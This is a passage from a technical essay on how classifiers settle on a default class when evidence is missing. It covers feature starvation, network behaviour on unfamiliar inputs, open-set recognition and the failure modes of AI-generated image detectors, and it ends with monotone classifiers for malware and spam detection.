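Once the network recognises the first digit as zero with p₁ = 0.99, the second digit can change this probability by at most 0.01. The small remaining signal pushes p₂ up, even if the second digit is a 7.

In 20,000 tests of ten such networks, Xu found 94 cases where a network got the product right but misread a digit, and the product was zero in all of them. In 66 of these, the network recognised the zero and misread the other digit as a different non-zero digit. In another 26, it read the other digit as a second zero. When Xu changed the operation so that 7 took the role of zero, all 33 such errors involved 7.

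Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic, since misreading one digit leaves a product unchanged only if the other digit is zero. Xu simulated independent misreadings at each network's error rates and got 6.2 such cases per network, compared with the 9.4 actually observed. Only the difference can be an effect of training. The networks still read 97% of the pairs correctly, because each digit usually appears with a non-zero digit and gets its error signal from those pairs. Starvation does far more damage in the one-feature model, where B's features have no other source of error signals.

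### Which class becomes the default

In the one-feature model, B becomes the default because its examples share no feature that the model can use. Examples of a real class usually share some features, and the default then depends on those features, as in the contract example. Let x₁ again be the termination clause and x₂ the word "perpetual". If both are equally easy to detect, the two classes push b equally in opposite directions, so it stays at zero. Gradient descent then reaches the third formula from the first section, z = 4x₁ − 4x₂, which has no default.

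Now suppose that the clause comes in n different wordings, each of which needs its own feature and appears in one nth of the "yes" contracts. The word "perpetual" still appears in every "no" contract. A linear classifier trained for long enough approaches the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that still separate the training examples by a given margin. (Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, use a similar result for deep networks.) With v as the weight of each wording and u as the weight of "perpetual", the task is to minimise

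b² + nv² + u²

with b + v = 4 for the "yes" contracts and b + u = −4 for the "no" contracts. Substituting v = 4 − b and u = −4 − b and setting the derivative to zero gives

b = 4(n − 1)/(n + 2)

A contract with neither the clause nor the word has only b as its logit.

| Wordings of the clause | Logit with neither feature | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% |
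| 10 | 3 | 95% |
| 100 | 3.9 | 98% |

The default class is therefore the one whose examples have less in common. With ten wordings, each wording has a weight of 1 and "perpetual" has a weight of −7, so most of the score for "yes" comes from the bias term. This happens even though the classes are the same size and every wording is perfect evidence. A deep network might remove this imbalance by learning to treat all the wordings as one feature, but it would need enough error signal.

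Class size matters mostly early in training. If 90% of the examples belong to A, training first pushes b in the one-feature model upwards with a strength of 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4, so the model initially labels an input without h as A. Later b has to become negative, because the model can't fit the examples of B any other way. The default can therefore change from the larger class to the class without a shared feature, and it may depend on when the developer stops training.

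Class imbalance may also have the opposite effect and favour the smaller class as the default, because the network learns the larger class's features first. Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed that in their simplified network, the time needed to reach a given confidence on a class is inversely proportional to that class's share of the examples. If one class has 80% of the examples, the network takes four times as long to learn the other. But their network has no bias terms, and a bias term can favour the larger class before the network has learned any features.

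Extreme imbalance can make a network learn only to give the default answer. In *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023) trained a network designed to produce readable logical rules. Its task was to identify bird species from lists of attributes by answering "true" or "false" for each species. With three species it made no errors. With 200 species its accuracy was 0.5%, the same as random guessing, because it had learned to answer "false" for all of them.

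For every bird, 199 of the 200 correct answers are "false". If the network always gives "true" a probability of 1/200, its loss is about 0.03 per answer, compared with 0.69 for a probability of one half. It can therefore remove about 95% of the initial loss without using the input. The attributes contained the information needed, since a simple decision tree identified every bird. The network also identified every bird once Baugh and colleagues added a fixed layer that required exactly one species to be true and trained the network with a loss that compares the species with one another.

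Psychologists call a similar asymmetry the feature-positive effect. Around 1970, Jenkins and Sainsbury trained pigeons to distinguish two displays that differed in a single feature. The birds learned easily when the feature was on the display that brought food, but often failed when it was on the other one. Later experiments found that people also find it harder to learn from the absence of a feature. This parallel is not evidence about networks. The pigeons' learning depended on which display brought food, but in the one-feature model, swapping the names of the two classes only reverses the signs of the weights.

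### What networks do with unfamiliar inputs

Kang and colleagues found that networks' answers to inputs unlike the training data often drift towards a constant, rather than becoming erratic and overconfident as many researchers had assumed. This constant tends to be close to the optimal constant solution, which is the best guess without the input. In ordinary classification, that guess is the share of each class in the training labels.

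"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" reports experiments with networks trained on eight datasets, including product reviews and photographs of objects, faces and skin lesions. The networks were tested on altered or unfamiliar material, such as sketches, blurred faces and reviews by other customers. A simple classifier was trained to tell each test set from the training data, as a measure of how unfamiliar the test set was. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions usually were to the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimizes training loss when the input is ignored. The pattern held for three loss functions and for both transformers and convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

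Some of the networks predicted both a value and its uncertainty. The predicted uncertainty grew as the inputs became less familiar, so unfamiliar inputs don't always make outputs smaller.

Each layer multiplies its input features by weights and adds bias terms. After training, the weights respond strongly only to a few directions (particular combinations of features), and familiar inputs produce features along those directions. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them, so the product of weights and features shrinks. This shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer while the bias terms stay the same, so the bias terms increasingly determine the output. When Kang and colleagues set the features at a late layer to zero and ran the remaining layers, the output was close to the optimal constant solution.

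The default also depends on the loss function. In one experiment, networks predicted the reward for each possible answer: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns −3.5 on average, which is worse than abstaining. As the images became noisier, the networks abstained more often. Standard classifiers almost never abstained, because their training did not reward it.

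Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. When they altered handwritten digits to fool a network, the features became larger and the predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened when they added speckled noise to face photographs given to a network that estimates age. Its estimates rose as the noise increased, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. So when an unfamiliar input contains something that resembles a learned feature, the network does not fall back on its default.

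The review dataset is weaker evidence than the others. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, and models are often less confident about misclassified inputs anyway. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) concludes from earlier studies that unknown inputs do not consistently have smaller or larger features than known ones. This does not necessarily contradict Kang and colleagues, who mainly measured the size of the features after multiplication by the weights. Large features can still produce a small result when multiplied by the weights.

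### Why a detector with balanced classes can be certain

For two classes of the same size, the optimal constant solution is a probability of 50% for each. If networks' outputs move towards it on unfamiliar inputs, a detector trained on balanced data should give probabilities near 50% for those inputs. One-sided detectors are often confident instead. For example, the subtraction network answered "+" with near certainty when both numbers were blank, and the image detectors put unfamiliar pictures in their sink class.

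The one-feature model resolves this conflict. When its only feature is zero, the logit is −3 and the probability of A is 5%, not 50%. Half of the training examples have a feature value of exactly zero, and all of them belong to B, so training fitted the answer at zero directly to their labels rather than leaving it as a side effect of training on other inputs. In a task with ten kinds of objects, each class normally has its own features and no class has examples near zero, so the answer at zero can stay close to the class shares.

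An input can fall in the region near zero because it belongs to B or because the network does not detect its features. The model therefore labels an unfamiliar example of A as B, with the same confidence as it labels a typical example of B.

Kang and colleagues' theory allows for this. Their proof that training inputs have large features assumes a network without bias terms, whose output is zero whenever its features are zero. Such a network cannot fit any class whose features are all near zero. They then add a bias term to the last layer and show that it depends on the margin points, the training examples that the network classifies correctly by the smallest margin. The bias term approximates the optimal constant solution if these examples contain the classes in the same proportions as the whole training set. Otherwise, it can favour one class even when the training set is balanced.

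Their formula counts all margin points equally, which would make b zero in the one-feature model. But the examples of A lose their error signal sooner because w also helps to fit them, so the examples of B change b more throughout training. So a detector's certainty about unfamiliar inputs depends less on class balance than on whether one class can be fitted without features. This is an inference from the mechanism, since Kang and colleagues did not test a detector of this kind.

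### Novelty as missing familiarity

In open-set recognition, a classifier must name the categories it knows and flag inputs from categories absent from its training data. A common method calls an input novel if its highest logit is low. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that such methods detect that familiar features are missing, not that new ones are present. This is a reversed rule, because the task is to find novelty but the method looks for familiarity and answers "novel" when it finds too little.

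A reversed rule of this kind is likely to fail in two ways. It may call a familiar object novel if something covers most of it, a weakness that Dietterich and Guyer examined. It may also miss a novel object that has enough familiar features. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that detectors relying on familiar features consistently miss anomalies made up of truly new features. The paper reduced these misses by also measuring how much of an input the familiar features leave unexplained.

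Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that attackers should find it very easy to make a novel image look familiar to such methods, because raising one logit is enough. Making a familiar image look novel should be harder, because the attacker has to lower the logits of many categories. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, using a small network trained on 20 categories of images that had to separate them from 180 others. Attacks that raised familiarity could lift the median score above 99% of the original scores, but attacks that lowered familiarity could not push the median below 99% of them.

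The prediction about the scores was right, but the effect on detection depended on what the attacker knew. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that, before any attack, a random familiar image scored higher than a random novel one 83% of the time. When the attacker did not know which images were novel and altered all of them, raising familiarity did less damage than lowering it, because all the scores rose together and largely kept their order. When the attacker knew which images were novel and altered only those, raising their familiarity in many small steps reduced the figure to 1%. Lowering the familiarity of only the familiar images reduced it to 6%. The study used one dataset and one type of network, so the exact figures may not hold for others.

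Rabinowitz and colleagues accept the familiarity hypothesis as a description of existing methods but argue that the network often contains more information than those methods use. Many weights in the last layer are close to zero, since a feature that helps recognise one category may be irrelevant to another. Multiplying by these weights suppresses such features, although an unknown input may activate them in unusual ways. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this the attenuation hypothesis.

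The COSTARR method compares an input's features with the average for the predicted category, both before and after this multiplication. It then multiplies the similarity by the rescaled highest logit. For one category, the average logit was 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for unknown images, which makes the two groups hard to tell apart. Their average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37, respectively.

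In tests with five large image networks and four sets of unknown images, COSTARR had the highest overall accuracy in every combination. On a set designed to avoid overlap with the training categories, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 69%, from 64% with the highest logit alone. Its advantage over the best earlier method was sometimes tiny, such as 75.6% against 75.5%. In the newest network, using only the features from before the multiplication, or only those from after it, worked almost as well as using both, which weakens the claim that a good method needs both.

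COSTARR still measures how far an input departs from what is familiar, so it does not recognise novelty directly. But its results suggest that some apparent starvation occurs only in the last layer. A network may compute features that would distinguish an unfamiliar input from its default class but give them almost no weight in the answer.

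## What happened when image detectors made "real" the default?

Detectors of generated images, whose positive class is "fake", are the best-documented case of a harmful default class. Ojha and colleagues, who introduced the term "sink class", studied a detector that other researchers published in 2020. Its balanced training set contained 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images made by ProGAN. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained to fool a second network that classifies images as real or generated.

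The detector was already known to recognise images from some other GANs. Ojha and colleagues also tested it on two diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, and on a small open version of DALL-E. Each test set had equal numbers of real and fake images.

| Source of the fakes | Real images correct | Fake images correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.64% | 62.91% | 80.77% |
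| GauGAN | 99.4% | 59.1% | 79.25% |
| latent diffusion | 99.61% | 3.05% | 51.33% |
| guided diffusion | 99.14% | 4.67% | 51.9% |
| DALL-E (open version) | 99.61% | 4.9% | 52.26% |

The last three averages are close to 50%, the expected score of a detector that ignores the image. If such a detector answers "real" with probability q, it should get a share q of the real images and 1 − q of the fakes right, so its expected average is 50% for any q. Tossing a coin (q = 0.5) therefore gives the same expected average as always answering "real" (q = 1). The difference shows in the per-class recall, the share of each class that the detector labels correctly. The expected recall is 50% for both classes with the coin, but always answering "real" gives 100% for real images and 0% for fakes.

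On latent diffusion images, the detector almost always answered "real". It could still distinguish fakes from photographs slightly, flagging the fakes about eight times as often (3.05% against 0.39%). Even on GAN images, it erred mostly towards "real", missing about 40% of the fakes from CycleGAN and GauGAN but mislabelling fewer than 2% of the photographs.

### Why unfamiliar fakes counted as real

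Ojha and colleagues then compared the features in the detector's second-to-last layer for four groups of images: ProGAN fakes, the photographs used to train ProGAN, latent diffusion fakes, and photographs from LAION, a large collection of images from the web. They plotted the features with t-SNE, which places similar points close together on a plane. The ProGAN fakes formed one cluster, and the other three groups were mixed in a second. The ProGAN cluster was also denser, which the researchers take as a sign that the network could find a common property in these images more easily than in photographs. But t-SNE can distort densities, so the mixing of the other three groups is stronger evidence than the difference in density.

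To see what that property might be, they subtracted a blurred copy from each image, which leaves the fine detail, and averaged the result over 2,000 images from each source. They then computed the frequency spectrum, in which repeating patterns stand out. The spectra for StarGAN and CycleGAN showed a distinct repeating pattern. The spectra for the two diffusion models lacked it and looked like that of real photographs. This fits the detector's partial success on other GANs and its failure on diffusion images, but proving that the detector uses the pattern would take an experiment that adds it to photographs or removes it from fakes.

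Ojha and colleagues argue that the pattern alone was enough to reduce the training error, so the network learned hardly anything about photographs. The one-feature model predicts the same if class A is "fake" and class B is "real". All ProGAN images come from the same kind of network, while photographs may have very little in common. The resulting rule is one-sided but not reversed, like the contract rule that checks only for the heading "Termination".

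The failure also occurred when the researchers trained the same kind of network on latent diffusion images. It did well on related generators but badly on GANs, with an average precision of only 60.17%. Average precision measures how well a detector's scores rank fakes above photographs, regardless of the threshold. Random scores get about 50% when there are equal numbers of both.

### Features that were not trained for the task

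As a remedy, Ojha and colleagues proposed using features that had not been trained to tell real images from fake ones. They took these from CLIP, a network that had learned to match images with captions from 400 million pairs, and left its weights unchanged. CLIP turns each image into 768 numbers. In one version of the method, a new image gets the label of the most similar images in the ProGAN training set. To count as real, an image then has to resemble photographs more than fakes, and lacking the ProGAN pattern is no longer enough. The other version trains a linear classifier on the 768 numbers.

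| Method | Latent diffusion | Average of 19 test sets |
|---|---|---|
| original detector | 51.33% | 64.73% |
| original detector, best threshold for each test set | 63.15% | 76.26% |
| CLIP with all its weights retrained | 50.74% | 60.57% |
| unchanged CLIP, nearest neighbours | 91.29% | 84.25% |
| unchanged CLIP, linear classifier | 94.19% | 81.38% |

When the researchers retrained all of CLIP to separate ProGAN images from photographs, it was no better than the original detector (third row). The gain therefore did not come from a larger or better network.

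The second row tests whether the detector's scores separated fakes from photographs well and only its threshold was badly placed. Ojha and colleagues used the correct labels to choose the best threshold for each test set, which no real user could do. This raised accuracy on StyleGAN images from 69.24% to 93.11%, so the scores had already separated most of those fakes from photographs. It helped much less on latent diffusion images, because the scores separated those fakes from photographs poorly.

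How much a threshold can correct also depends on the detector. In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) added a constant to the logits of nine detectors, chosen using 100 images from each test set. When those images were labelled, each detector's average accuracy rose by about 5 to 16 percentage points on GenImage, a benchmark with eight generators. RINE, a detector that uses CLIP, went from 53.24% to 97.34% on images from the generator GLIDE. The 2020 design, retrained on Stable Diffusion images, stayed at about 49% on BigGAN. Both had started near 50%, but RINE's scores already separated nearly all the GLIDE fakes from the photographs, while the older design's scores barely separated the BigGAN fakes from photographs at any threshold.

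### Detectors that also learn signs of "real"

An unfamiliar fake may also end up as "real" because the detector finds something in it that it has learned to associate with photographs. Rajan and Lee (2025), in *Stay-Positive*, developed a way to distinguish this from missing evidence. It starts from the last layer of a detector, which combines features h₁, h₂ and so on into the logit for "fake":

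z = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

The features come out of a ReLU, so none of them is negative. A feature with a positive weight can therefore only push the logit towards "fake", and one with a negative weight can only push it towards "real". Grouping the terms by the sign of their weights gives

fake score F = sum of all wᵢhᵢ with wᵢ > 0

real score R = sum of all wᵢhᵢ with wᵢ < 0

z = b + F + R

F is never negative and R is never positive. With the usual threshold, the detector labels an image "fake" if b + F is larger than the absolute value of R. If no feature has a negative weight, R is always zero, and the detector can miss a fake only because F is too small. If some features have negative weights, the detector can also miss a fake whose F is as high as usual, because R offsets too much of it.

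The split describes only the last layer. Suppose a feature h is 1 for compressed images and 0 for others, and the last layer gives it a weight of −3. An earlier layer could instead compute the opposite feature, h′ = 1 − h, and the last layer could give it a weight of +3. Because −3h = 3h′ − 3, the two networks have identical logits if the second network's bias is lower by 3. Compression raises the real score in the first network and lowers the fake score in the second. Rajan and Lee point out this possibility, which means that a real score of zero does not prove that a detector ignores signs of "real".

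Their first case involves WEBP, a compression format for web images. Many detectors learn from photographs in LSUN, a collection whose creators compressed the images with WEBP and then saved them in a lossless format, so the file type no longer shows that they were compressed. Rajan and Lee trained one detector on photographs from LSUN and another collection, COCO, and a second detector on COCO alone. For both detectors, the fakes were copies of the photographs that had passed through a latent diffusion model's autoencoder, which compresses an image and decodes it again. These copies had no WEBP traces.

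Rajan and Lee tested the detectors on 500 new photographs and 500 Stable Diffusion images, compressing only the fakes, with increasing strength. The first detector's average precision fell as compression increased, but leaving the LSUN photographs out of training largely prevented the drop. The first detector had therefore learned WEBP as a sign of "real", much as the contract model learned the word "perpetual" as a sign of "no". If compression had simply destroyed the generator's traces, changing the training photographs would not have prevented most of the drop.

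The second case is a detector that Corvi and colleagues published in 2023, which was trained on images from the original latent diffusion model (LDM). It did poorly on images from FLUX, a newer generator that also uses an autoencoder. Rajan and Lee passed 3,000 of the detector's own training photographs through both autoencoders, producing pairs of fakes with the same content. The FLUX versions had much lower fake scores, as expected if they lack the traces the detector had learned to recognize, but their real scores were also often stronger. Rajan and Lee suspect that the detector had learned to treat fine detail as a sign of "real", because LDM's autoencoder reproduces details such as small text badly and FLUX's reproduces them well.

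The features must still have contained evidence of FLUX, because average precision on FLUX images rose from 57.25% to 99.33% when Rajan and Lee retrained only the last layer and allowed no negative weights. The original detector also had trouble with photographs that Stable Diffusion had partly repainted. With half of the pixels repainted, its average precision was 6.13%, barely above the 4.8% expected from random scores on a test with 300 such images and 6,000 photographs. Presumably the untouched half supplied enough signs of "real" to outweigh any evidence from the repainted half.

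Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, traced another false sign in the same detector to image size. All its training fakes measured 256 by 256 pixels, while many photographs were larger. Training cut random sections from the images and resized them to 256 by 256. This shrank many sections of photographs but could only enlarge sections of fakes or leave them the same size. The detector learned to treat shrinking as a sign of "real". Rajan and Lee found that it also treats enlargement as a sign of "fake", so resizing can cause errors in both directions. Training on autoencoder copies avoids this problem because each copy is the same size as its photograph.

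False signs also complicate the original ProGAN study, whose training photographs came from LSUN. Rajan and Lee trained the same type of network on the same 720,000 images, though with a different procedure, and WEBP compression clearly reduced its ability to detect StyleGAN fakes. So these data contain a shared sign of "real" that a network can learn. Ojha and colleagues' main finding probably still holds, because their detector labelled over 99% of the LAION photographs "real" and nearly all of those are unlikely to have had the same traces. But the claim that the detector had learned nothing about photographs may be too strong.

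Weaker evidence suggests that newer detectors use signs of both classes. Song, Liu and colleagues, in *Dual-Branch Asymmetric Discrepancy Learning Based on Fake Image Pattern-Coexistence*, divided images into 16 patches and estimated how each patch affected the outputs of two detectors, NPR and SAFE. In photographs, the patches consistently shifted the output towards "real". In fakes, some shifted it towards "fake" and others towards "real". However, their method, SHAP, measures effects relative to a reference, so a patch with fewer artefacts than the reference would count towards "real" even in a detector that relies only on artefacts.

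### How the two failures differ

A detector with no evidence to tell fakes from photographs gives both similar scores, so its AUC (the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random photograph) is about 50%. A misleading cue can push the AUC far below 50% by making fakes look more real than photographs.

In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) produced an extreme example. They fine-tuned a large pretrained network on GenImage data in which every photograph was a JPEG and every fake a PNG. The detector caught only 1.2% of fakes saved as JPEGs. The researchers also made four versions of each test image, including a JPEG and a WEBP, and tested every pairing of a photograph version with a fake version. In the worst pairing, the AUC was 11.96%. When they resized whole images before training instead of cropping them at the original resolution, the detector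 caught 51.9% of the JPEG fakes, probably because resizing weakens the traces of compression.

Published detectors have this problem too, though less severely. Xu and colleagues tested ten trained detectors and swapped the formats of the photographs and the fakes. For eight of the detectors, the swap changed the AUC by an average of 5.7 to 35.7 percentage points.

| Detector | What it has learned | Which fakes it misses |
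|---|---|---|
| ProGAN detector studied by Ojha and colleagues | mainly one-sided: patterns of ProGAN and related GANs | fakes from other types of generator |
| network that Rajan and Lee trained on the same images | two-sided: GAN patterns, and WEBP traces as a false sign of "real" | also fakes compressed with WEBP |
| LDM detector of Corvi and colleagues | two-sided: LDM traces, and WEBP, shrinking and perhaps fine detail as false signs of "real" | compressed or shrunken fakes, and many from FLUX |
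| network fine-tuned by Xu and colleagues | two-sided: mostly the file format | fakes saved as JPEG |

A one-sided detector fails when the generator changes. A detector that relies on a false sign, such as file format, can fail even on a generator it was trained on if someone saves the image in another format. Adding fakes from more generators to the training data helps with the first problem but does little for the second if all the new fakes still differ from the photographs in format or size.

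### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Many newer detectors still label most unfamiliar fakes "real". In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025), Li, Yan and colleagues retrained 11 detectors on images from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4 for their benchmark, AIGIBench. The table gives the percentage of real and of fake images that six of the detectors labelled correctly. R3GAN is a recent GAN, WFIR is a set of generated faces, and BlendFace is a program that puts one person's face into a picture of another. CLIPDetection is the CLIP-based method of Ojha and colleagues.

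| Detector | R3GAN (real / fake) | WFIR (real / fake) | BlendFace (real / fake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.1 / 2.0 | 95.4 / 3.6 | 92.7 / 0.0 |
| NPR | 93.2 / 8.4 | 95.3 / 7.9 | 89.0 / 0.0 |
| SAFE | 96.6 / 91.2 | 100.0 / 20.7 | 93.8 / 0.8 |
| AIDE | 86.7 / 99.0 | 99.9 / 42.9 | 79.7 / 23.2 |
| CLIPDetection | 72.9 / 94.1 | 48.0 / 91.9 | 64.6 / 5.5 |
| FreqNet | 64.7 / 59.9 | 30.2 / 89.3 | 46.2 / 0.3 |

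ResNet-50 and NPR behaved much like the ProGAN detector did on diffusion images. CLIPDetection and FreqNet made the opposite error on the generated faces. They caught about 90% of the fakes but also labeled more than half of the photographs fake. On BlendFace, ten of the 11 detectors caught at most 6.2% of the fakes. Missing evidence cannot fully explain this, because NPR flagged 11% of the photographs but none of the face swaps, and FreqNet flagged 54% of the photographs but 0.3% of the swaps. Something in the photographs must have pushed these detectors toward "fake" more than anything in the swaps did.

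Some detectors also default to "real" on Chameleon, a collection of particularly realistic generated images. *Redefining Generalization in Visual Domains* (2025) reports that AIDE labelled 99.93% of Chameleon's real images correctly but only 6.1% of its fakes. The published version of Ojha and colleagues' linear classifier, the 2023 remedy, got 97.94% and 3.58%, so it had the same sink class on these harder images. A retrained version caught 53.49% of the fakes, but its accuracy on real images fell to 75.63%. NPR leaned towards "fake" on GenImage (58% of real images and 93.4% of fakes correct) and towards "real" on Chameleon (98.31% and 10.16%), so a single detector can err in different directions on different datasets.

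Training data can also make a detector default to "fake". *SSAFE* (2026) reports that a detector trained on 50,000 images from a dataset called OpenFake labelled every image from GPT-Image-1 as fake, but labelled only 29.7% of modern photographs as real. When trained on 10,000 carefully selected images, it labelled 94.2% of the GPT-Image-1 images as fake and 98.3% of the photographs as real.

Editing and compression can have a similar effect. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 detectors with images from 42 generators and applied chains of up to five changes, such as blurring, recompression and watermarks. Even mild processing made the detectors much less accurate, largely because they called more photographs fake. Among conventional detectors that the team had not retrained, the best had an AUC of only 55% on the hardest processed images.

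The strongest results on the newest generators come from SaySee, the detector that Xu and colleagues published in November 2026. It does not learn from generated images. It uses a pretrained network that represents images and text in the same way, and checks whether an image lies closer to descriptions of generated images or of real ones. It then corrects the score for format, image type and content, whose effects it estimates from real images. On eight test sets with recent generators, its average AUC was 96.3%, compared with at most 90.0% for earlier detectors. Yet at its standard threshold it labelled 98.5% of the real images correctly and only 76.5% of the fakes. A lower threshold raised the share of fakes it caught to 86.2%, but also raised the share of real images it called fake from 1.5% to 7.9%.

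SaySee did worst on a set of mostly text layouts made by GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. It recognised 99.7% of the real images there but caught only 17.8% of the fakes. It detected images from the same two generators far more often in other test sets, and Xu and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to the text-heavy content and to processing by the set's creators, and much less to the generators. SaySee's AUC on this set was 87.5%, so the threshold was part of the problem. A detector can therefore strongly favour "real" without having learned the fingerprint of a particular generator.

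## When is a default the right design?

A detector has to give some answer when it finds no evidence, so developers can choose which class is the default but can't avoid having one. Two research groups in image forensics responded in opposite ways to the same failure, in which detectors use "real" as a sink class. Rajan and Lee keep "real" as the default and restrict the detector to signs of "fake". Dhakal, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *SimLBR*, try to make "fake" the default.

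### "Real" unless there is a trace

Rajan and Lee argue that a detector should call an image fake if and only if it contains artefacts of a generator. Signs of "real" are unnecessary at best, and they can mislead, as the WEBP traces did. Their method, Stay-Positive, removes such signs from the last step of the calculation:

1. Train a detector in the usual way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, so that the features no longer change.
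3. Reset the last layer's weights and bias term to zero and train them again on the same images.
4. After each training step, replace any negative weight with zero.

No feature can now lower the logit for "fake", so the bias must be negative. Otherwise the detector would classify every image as fake. An image without generator traces gets this negative bias as its logit and counts as real.

Besides the large improvement on FLUX images, retraining raised the average precision of Corvi and colleagues' LDM detector on half-repainted photographs from 6.13% to 97.48%. On images from VQDM, a latent diffusion model with a different architecture, accuracy at the usual threshold rose from 80.86% to 98.97%. Retraining did little harm on generators that the detector already handled well. On Midjourney images, for example, accuracy fell from 99.67% to 99.31%.

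When Rajan and Lee kept the last layer's weights non-negative from the start and trained the whole network that way, accuracy on real images suffered. They suspect that the earlier layers then learn opposite features, such as "has no WEBP traces", so that the absence of these traces in any photograph counts as evidence for "fake". Freezing the features prevents the network from learning more of these opposites during retraining.

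It cannot remove those already learned in the first round of training. A feature might respond only if an image has LDM traces and lacks WEBP traces, and compressing a fake as WEBP would then switch the feature off. This is a hypothesis, but it fits one result. The retrained detectors resisted WEBP compression better than the originals, but not as well as a detector that had never seen WEBP photographs in training.

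Stay-Positive also leaves false signs of "fake" in place. For example, the retrained LDM detector still treated enlargement as a sign that an image was fake. When Rajan and Lee retrained a detector of GAN images, its accuracy fell from almost 100% to 86.75% on two test sets whose "real" images came from a video game. The game images share some patterns with fakes, and the retrained detector could no longer use signs of "real" to offset those patterns.

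### "Fake" unless it looks like a photograph

Image generators keep changing while photographs change little, so Dhakal and colleagues argue that a detector should learn a tight boundary around photographs and call everything outside it fake. The most direct way to do this is to train on photographs alone and flag whatever looks unusual. They tried this with a one-class support vector machine, a standard tool for finding outliers, and it did much worse than their own method. Good fakes are often too similar to photographs to stand out.

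SimLBR therefore does use fakes in training, but only in diluted form. A large pretrained network, DINOv3, turns each image into a list of numbers, and its weights stay fixed. Some training examples are plain photographs with the label "real". For the others, the method takes the numbers of a photograph, L_R, and those of a fake, L_F, and blends them:

L = αL_R + (1 − α)L_F

The photograph makes up a random share α of each blend, between 0.5 and 0.8, but the blend is still labeled "fake". A small network then learns to tell blends from plain photographs.

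Suppose a single feature is 0 in photographs and 1 in the training fakes. Without blending, the boundary could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a fake from a new generator with a value of 0.3 might be classified as real. The blends have values between 0.2 and 0.5, so the boundary has to lie below 0.2, and the new fake is classified as fake. However, blending only moves the boundary on the side where the training fakes are. An image that differs from photographs in some other feature could still be classified as real, so blending does not guarantee that "fake" is the default for everything unfamiliar.

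Dhakal and colleagues trained the same small network with and without blending. The table gives the percentage of each class that it labelled correctly.

| Training fakes | Test set | Fakes: without → with blending | Photographs: without → with blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | Chameleon | 7.2 → 75.8 | 99.0 → 90.7 |
| ProGAN | AIGC (16 generators) | 54.1 → 82.1 | 99.3 → 94.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Chameleon | 89.0 → 93.0 | 86.9 → 80.1 |
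| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | GenImage | 85.8 → 93.9 | 97.8 → 95.1 |
| DiffusionSat | satellite images | 48.3 → 78.9 | 99.5 → 99.3 |

In all five tests, the detector caught more fakes with blending but also mislabelled more photographs, as expected from a shift towards "fake". The gain far outweighed the loss in the first row but not in the third, where overall accuracy fell from 87.79% to 85.57%. The best earlier detector reached only 62.60% in that third test, so the improvement over it came from the DINOv3 features, not from blending.

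The benefit of blending also depends on those features. When the classifier used DINOv2, the previous version of the network, and was trained on Stable Diffusion, blending reduced the share of Chameleon fakes it caught from 60.7% to 39.2%. Dhakal and colleagues suspect that points halfway between two images are less meaningful in weaker feature spaces, but they leave this question to later work.

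Dhakal and colleagues also argue that average accuracy is a poor guide to how a detector will do on the next generator, so they add a worst-case measure, the lowest accuracy on any generator in the test. On GenImage, SimLBR's lowest accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 72.4% for the best of the earlier detectors in their comparison. On AIGC, it was 75.5% against 73.3%, although two earlier detectors had higher averages. The researchers call this measure an upper bound on worst-case performance because a future generator may be harder than any in the test.

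### Which class will stay the same?

Stay-Positive is the better choice if future generators leave the same traces as current ones. Rajan and Lee limit their claim to generators from a known family, so "real" in their system means "no trace of this family". Within the family, this default seems to work very well. On the five GenImage test sets made with latent diffusion models, the retrained LDM detector has a reported average accuracy of 99.5%, and SimLBR 95.8%. The comparison is rough because the two detectors had different training data. SimLBR's strength is in detecting images from outside the family. It was trained on Stable Diffusion and still reached 88.0% on BigGAN, which Rajan and Lee left out because it is another kind of generator.

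SimLBR is the better choice if new generators are unpredictable and photographs stay much as they are. Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge relying on the second condition but argue that better camera sensors change photographs only slightly. But people also edit, shrink and recompress photographs, and Gushchin and colleagues found that even mild processing made many detectors classify photographs as fake. Strong JPEG compression lowered SimLBR's average accuracy on AIGC from 88.4% to 73.5%, still the highest in the comparison.

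### When an attacker can add but not remove

In malware detection, the choice of default depends on which evidence an attacker can manipulate. An attacker can easily add harmless-looking content that does nothing. Removing malicious content is harder because the program needs it to do damage. Spam has a similar asymmetry. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) found in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that adding at most seven innocent words to each message got all the spam past two ordinary filters.

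A monotone classifier takes away this option, because its positive score can never fall when a feature is added or increased. In symbols, if no feature is smaller in x′ than in x, then f(x) ≤ f(x′). The simplest example is a weighted sum without negative weights. Let s be the number of suspicious features in a program and h the number of harmless-looking ones, and compare two detectors that answer "malicious" when the logit is above zero:

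ordinary: z = −2 + 4s − 1.5h

monotone: z = −2 + 4s
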